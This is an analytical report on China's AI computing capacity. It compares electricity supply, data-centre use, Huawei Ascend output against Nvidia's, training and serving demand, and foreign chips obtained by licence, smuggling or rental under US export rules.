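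China has a much clearer advantage in the amount of electricity than in its price. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency for 3,400 gigawatts of Chinese generating capacity, including 370 added in 2024. Weijin gives a higher figure for yearly additions, 429 gigawatts compared with 51 in the United States. Ma's summary dates these numbers to 2023, but the translated text dates them to 2024. Roytburg's *AI experts return from China stunned* (2025) quotes David Fishman, a specialist in Chinese electricity, on spare capacity.

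| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2024 | Over 10,000 TWh | Less than half as much | Ember, via Reuters |
| Generating capacity, end of 2025 | 3,800 GW | Less than half as much | The Economist |
| Capacity added in a year | 370–429 GW; over 500 GW in 2025 | 51 GW | University of Washington, Ma, The Economist |
| Capacity above peak need | 80–100% | About 15% | Fishman, via Roytburg |
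| Forecast | 400 GW spare by 2030 | 44 GW short for data centres, 2025–2028 | Goldman Sachs, via Gordon; Morgan Stanley, via Reuters |

Installed capacity overstates how much power China can rely on, because much of the new capacity is wind and solar. Generating 10,000 terawatt-hours a year requires an average output of about 1,140 gigawatts, a third of China's total installed capacity in 2024. Fishman's 80–100% margin probably counts wind and solar farms at their full rating, although they produce much less on a calm night. He adds that China could use idle coal plants if demand from AI grew faster than renewable power.

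Huawei's chips need very little of this. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, they would draw about 2.3 gigawatts, or 2.5 with ChinaTalk's 11% for cooling and other overheads. Half of these chips are 950PRs, which may use less. Lockwood lists a 950PR card at under 600 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies a chip's own power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling, which gives under 1.5 kilowatts per chip with cooling included.

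Running all of these chips at full power for a year would take about 22 terawatt-hours, or 0.2% of what China generates. China added 500 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. If that capacity produces a fifth of its rating on average, about nine days of building at that pace would add enough to power the year's Ascends.

China could even power enough Ascends to match Nvidia. Equalling Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would take about 46 million Ascend 950s, which would draw around 80 gigawatts with cooling. That is a fifth of the spare capacity that Goldman Sachs forecasts for China in 2030. But Huawei will make little more than a million of these chips this year.

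The pace of construction also suggests that power isn't holding China back. Ken Liu, a UBS analyst quoted by The Economist, says China built just 5 gigawatts of AI data centres in two years while adding roughly 900 gigawatts of generating capacity. He expects another 25 gigawatts of data centres by 2029, but only if China can make many more advanced chips. Filling 25 gigawatts would take about 14 million 950DTs. ChinaTalk reports that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, cut its capital spending by a quarter in one year because it couldn't get enough chips.

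Plentiful power gives Huawei more freedom in design. Patel and colleagues argue that a company with no shortage of power can sensibly choose larger systems and optical links, even though both use more electricity. Without that freedom, Huawei might not have been able to sell the CloudMatrix 384.

### How large an American shortage would have to be

A better argument for China's power advantage is that America is short of electricity, and even an efficient Nvidia chip can't run without it. If Chinese data centres can get connected to the grid and American ones can't, America's lead in usable computing power will be smaller than its lead in chip production.

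Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company was short of power rather than chips, and that chips would sit idle without powered buildings. OpenAI told the White House that the United States needs to add 100 gigawatts a year, about twice what it was adding. According to Reuters, US power plants waiting for a grid connection have nearly twice the capacity of all those already running. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told The Economist that China's power advantage should more than make up for its weaker chips by the late 2020s.

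Delays are also expensive. In *The Compute Coalition*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Phillips-Robins estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million, more than 5% of its total value. In the report's financial model, the time it takes to get power matters more than the price of energy or tax incentives. By this reasoning, China's main advantage is how quickly it can connect data centres to power, and whether electricity costs 3 or 6 cents matters much less.

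The evidence for 2026 shows that power is a real constraint on American data centres, but not how large a constraint. In March, The Economist described a huge backlog of data centres waiting for grid connections, local opposition to new ones, and companies building their own generators off the grid. None of these sources gives the number of Nvidia chips sitting idle. The price increases that Ford and King reported in August are weak evidence against a large idle stock, since customers with many chips they couldn't use would have less reason to pay more for new ones. But memory costs are driving those increases, and companies may buy early to secure a place in the queue.

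Epoch AI estimates 2026 totals of 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. For Huawei to match Nvidia, the shortage would have to leave about 96% of Nvidia's new computing power idle while every Ascend chip was running. Including the other Chinese designers lowers that figure only to about 94%, and allowing for the Ascends' lower utilisation would raise it again.

Morgan Stanley forecasts a shortfall of 44 gigawatts over four years, or 11 gigawatts a year if spread evenly. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would need about 15 gigawatts with cooling, if one in four is a Rubin drawing 3.2 kilowatts and the rest are B300s drawing 2. The table uses a severe case in which the whole of one year's shortfall falls on Nvidia's new chips, although many of them go to other countries and some American data centres use chips from other companies.

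| Nvidia's 2026 chips | H100-equivalents running | Relative to Huawei's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| Half idle | 11.5 million | 13 times |
| Short of 11 GW out of 15 | 6.2 million | 7 times |
| 90% idle | 2.3 million | 2.6 times |
| 96% idle | 0.9 million | Equal |

The real effect would be smaller than in the second row, because operators short of power would switch on their most efficient chips first. About 100,000 Rubins have as much rated computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output of Ascends, but they would draw about 0.35 gigawatts with cooling, while the Ascends would draw 2.5. A power shortage therefore makes efficient chips more valuable, and the United States has the more efficient ones.

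Most grid delays also only postpone computing power. If every Nvidia chip had to wait a full year for electricity, the 4.5 million chips that Nvidia sold in 2025 would start running in 2026. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, together they would provide five times as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output. American companies can also put chips in countries with spare power, an option that both ChinaTalk and the Carnegie report discuss.

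A longer shortage would do more damage, but American companies would need little new data centre capacity to match China's chip output. Some banks' forecasts imply that China could make about 5 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Matching that with Nvidia's Rubin chips would take about 2 gigawatts of new American data centres that year. American companies could build well over 2 gigawatts even if a shortage slowed them a great deal.

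### The data centres in China's west

Much of China's cheapest electricity is far from the eastern cities where most companies and users are. Wind and solar farms in the west sometimes produce more than the grid can carry, so operators have to cut their output. Reuters reports that China wasted 6.6% of its solar power this way in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9% a year earlier. In Tibet the share was 34%.

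The government is trying to move the electricity east and the computing west. It plans to expand its long-distance transmission capacity to 420 gigawatts by 2030. Since 2021, it has also encouraged companies, through a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Compute", to build data centres in places such as Inner Mongolia and Guizhou and send the data over optical fibre.

Many of the resulting data centres are nearly empty. Reuters' sources said that some use as little as 20% of their capacity. This differs from chip utilisation, because a data centre can be 20% used when most of its machines have no customer, even if the rest run efficiently.

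Reuters blames slow data transfer, which makes many of the sites unsuitable for work that needs an immediate response. Distance can't be the whole problem for language models, because light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre, less than the roughly 50 milliseconds the CloudMatrix took to generate each token with DeepSeek-R1. Congested or low-capacity networks could add much more delay. Training doesn't need a fast connection to users, so remote sites should suit it well if they have the right chips.

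Data centres with cheap power often lack the chips needed to train AI models. The Economist visited Yanggao, a county in the northern province of Shanxi with a giant data centre, cheap power, a cold climate and a river for cooling. A manager there said that less than 0.1% of its chips could do the intense calculations that training requires. The Economist also says that local governments mismanaged their investments and built many sites to low standards. Data centres are therefore underused partly because of the chip shortage and partly because they were built in the wrong places or for the wrong machines.

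Empty buildings that already have a grid connection could save time if Huawei's production grows. Trivium China expects construction of AI data centres to accelerate sharply once China solves its chip supply problems. But older halls may not suit the newest systems. A cabinet of 950DTs needs about 100 kilowatts and liquid cooling, and it puts 1,700 kilograms on less than a square metre of floor. Huawei's air-cooled server, which has eight chips and needs 14.5 kilowatts, would fit into more of these halls, but it uses about a third more energy per FP8 operation.

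## How much computing power is enough

Huawei's expected output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, close to what one leading American developer had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at that time, with Anthropic probably above 1 million. Nvidia's output is much larger than Huawei's, but Nvidia sells to the whole world, and no single developer gets more than a fraction of it.

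CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues for judging China by whether it can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match the Americans, rather than by its national total. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. Chinese officials already help decide which designers get SMIC's wafers, so they could plausibly direct finished chips too. So far, China has concentrated its chips only modestly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

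### One large training run

Suppose one developer had every Ascend that Huawei makes in 2026 and trained a model on them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 30% utilisation. An H100 performs 0.989 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so the run would come to:

880,000 × 0.989 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ operations

American developers rarely say how large their biggest training runs are, but two figures from McGuire allow a rough estimate. In December 2025 the largest data centre in operation, xAI's first Colossus, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. A 90-day run there at 30% utilisation would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. McGuire also says the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that continued through 2026, the largest runs are now around 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations, and Huawei's hypothetical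 run would be about three-quarters of that size.

But no single developer will ever have all those chips. Half are 950PRs, the prefill chips, which could be used for training, but less efficiently because their memory is slow. The other half will be split among many owners. The table shows how quickly the training run shrinks as a developer's share of the chips falls.

| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
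|---|---|---|
| All Ascends made in 2026 | 880,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 910Cs and 950DTs only | 504,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 910Cs only | 344,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| A fifth of the 910Cs and 950DTs | 100,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| The 160,000 950DTs that DeepSeek plans for one site | 80,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |

The run in the fourth row is probably the most realistic for a favoured developer. It is 23 times the size of Meituan's LongCat-2.0 run, the largest known on Chinese chips, but less than a tenth of the estimate for the biggest American runs. It also resembles the 100,000-chip runs that CSIS described as the American frontier when it made its projection for 2025.

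Timing puts China slightly further behind. Most of the 950DTs arrive at the end of the year or later, so a run that needed all of them could not start until 2027, when the American runs will presumably have grown again. Switching to FP8 would raise the figure in the first row to about 3.3 × 10²⁷, but American developers can make the same switch and would gain more than owners of 910Cs.

Huawei says that 100,000-chip clusters have become standard for training leading models with 10 trillion parameters, according to 杨. Huawei sells such clusters, so it has a reason to call them standard. The 950DT chips expected from Huawei in 2026 would fill three clusters of that size.

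### Serving users and running experiments

A finished model needs chips for as long as people use it. Huawei said in September 2026 that models in China process about 500 trillion tokens a day.

The CloudMatrix tests with DeepSeek-R1 make it possible to compare that with Huawei's output. The next table assumes that all of China's tokens come from a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. For decode, it uses the 910C's measured speed and a higher speed for the 950DT, in line with that chip's faster memory. For prefill, it assumes that the 950PR reaches the same 28% utilisation as the 910C.

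| Chip | Number made in 2026 | Job | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Reading prompts | 3,800 | 245 trillion |
| 910C | 430,000 | Writing answers | 1,943 | 72 trillion |
| 950DT | 320,000 | Writing answers | 2,400 | 67 trillion |
| All | 1.5 million | | | 384 trillion |

The chips Huawei makes in a year could serve about three-quarters of China's demand as of September if they ran at full capacity all the time and did nothing else. But demand peaks during the day and falls at night. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* assumes that serving chips are busy 55% of the time, which would cut the total to about 210 trillion tokens. On the other hand, many of China's tokens probably come from smaller models, which need less arithmetic, and operators can reuse stored results for repeated prompts.

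The computing power needed depends heavily on how much each token takes. For American business use, ChinaTalk assumes that one H100 handles 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, 500 trillion tokens a day would take 26 million H100s, about nine times as many as ChinaTalk thinks China has. The average Chinese token must take far less computing than that, or Huawei's count must include many tokens that take almost none.

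Whatever the right conversion is, demand is growing faster than Huawei's output. Huawei expects demand to reach around a million trillion tokens a day by 2030, a 2,000-fold increase. ChinaTalk puts worldwide growth at about fivefold a year, which would be a 625-fold increase over four years.

ChinaTalk also estimates demand by adding up the computing power that each kind of work uses, and gets a much smaller number. By its count, chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and everything else keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running at any moment. Allowing for idle time raises that to 431,000, and training adds 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. ChinaTalk then divides by 20%, its guess at the share of all China's chips in use at any given moment, to reach 2.8 million.

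That last step is shaky because the 558,000 already allows for idle time, and dividing by 20% multiplies it by five. At 10% the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. ChinaTalk's separate count of chips also came to 2.8 million, but the agreement is weak evidence when the demand estimate depends so heavily on one guess. The minimum is a more useful starting point. If serving demand grew fivefold from there and training stayed flat, China would need about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. With tenfold growth, it would need about 4.4 million.

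Estimates like these also measure what people do with the chips they have. When chips are short, laboratories run fewer experiments and services limit their users, and the estimates don't count that unmet demand. DeepSeek has said repeatedly that computing power is its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in the December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model. MiniMax also cited limited computing power as the reason for redesigning its M4 model in 2026.

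Capital spending supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones in late 2025, and that Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. He attributes the gap to the chip shortage. But Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they might spend less even if they could buy chips freely.

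Orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent suggest that they would still spend a good deal more on chips than they do. The three companies have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. That is nearly three times the revenue Huawei expected from its AI chips in 2026. Orders can shrink before delivery, but companies don't usually order on this scale when domestic supply is meeting their needs.

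### Foreign chips in China and abroad

Chinese developers have never relied on Chinese chips alone. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the count of chips, covers roughly the period to the end of 2025:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
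| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Domestic chips made up about a third of ChinaTalk's total for China and half of the computing power physically in the country. Epoch AI's customs data, which show about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 ending up in China, fit this reasonably well. Without the rented part, ChinaTalk's total is 9% of its world estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents.

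Chinese designers will add another 1.1 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than they made in all previous years combined. If nothing else changed, domestic chips would then be just over half of the total. Rented capacity has probably grown too, so the real share is likely lower. Many of the chips counted as domestic also contain foreign dies or memory.

**Licensed H200s.** Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and received US approval for more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If nearly all of the approved chips were H200s, they would equal Huawei's whole output for 2026, but few have reached the mainland.

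China's government is now the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s were delivered to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while Reuters' sources said that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland.

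Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans to send more, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no such sales.

The $2.4 billion casts some doubt on the Hong Kong figure. An eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China in late 2025, or roughly $37,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 65,000 chips, or 130,000 at half the price. Unless the Hong Kong figure is too high, most of the 600,000 chips must have come from earlier sales or other sellers.

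**Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is higher than ChinaTalk's. Both estimates could shift with new evidence. News of a single plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Prices show that demand for these chips is still strong. By October 2026 an H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan, three times as much as a year earlier. That is 750,000 yuan per chip, including the chip's share of the server. A 950DT card, which has half the rated speed, cost about 250,000 yuan.

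Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, especially in Southeast Asia. This rented capacity is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. Distance seems unlikely to make it much less useful for large training runs, because the chips in a run need fast links to each other, not to the developer's office. ChinaTalk is more doubtful because of the delay in sending data so far. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who thinks this may have happened abroad.

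A new American rule could remove much of this capacity. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, says the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get around the chip controls. It took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s or 200 B300s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

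If enforcement ended all the rentals in ChinaTalk's count, China would have about 3 million H100-equivalents left, about 70% of them in domestic chips. Losing future chips might matter more than losing the current rentals. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of data-centre revenue next year. At $40,000 per B300, that revenue would buy 2.5 to 3.6 million H100-equivalents, three to four times Huawei's 2026 output. However, some of the revenue is for networking equipment, and some of the chips would have served customers from other countries, because the rule also restricts sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

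### Enough for a few developers

There is a decent case that Chinese chips can supply enough computing power for a few leading developers. ChinaTalk estimates that all the training in China, including experiments, takes about 298 million H100-hours a year. The hypothetical 90-day run on all of Huawei's 2026 chips would use 1.9 billion H100-hours. Even a fifth of the 910Cs and 950DTs, running all year, would provide about three times ChinaTalk's national total.

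Beijing also acts as though it can wait. The H200s reportedly in Hong Kong would provide more 16-bit computing power than all the 910Cs and 950DTs that Huawei is making this year, and China could have them within weeks. McGuire thought in 2025 that China was refusing weaker Nvidia chips to negotiate for better ones, but it has now been offered better ones and still lets in only a few. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips. Officials may be accepting slower progress now in return for a stronger Huawei later, so they don't necessarily think the domestic chips are good enough.

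According to The Information, as cited by Reuters, Chinese officials offered Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to use Chinese chips for serving. The officials seem to think Chinese chips are good enough for serving but not yet for the most demanding training.

The shortage mostly hurts users outside the few favoured laboratories. ChinaTalk's estimate of training includes five major laboratories, ten middling ones and five state or military users. If each major laboratory got 100,000 H100-equivalents of this year's 910Cs and 950DTs, almost none would be left for the other fifteen users. The five major laboratories would also have to divide their share between training, experiments and customers. A laboratory with a tenth of a rival's chips can still copy a method that works, but it can't test as many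 ideas to find a new one.

Concentrating chips also becomes less effective as training runs grow. If runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year, the largest in 2028 would need about 20 million H100-equivalents for 90 days at 30% utilisation. Even if runs only doubled in size each year, the largest would need 4.6 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM.
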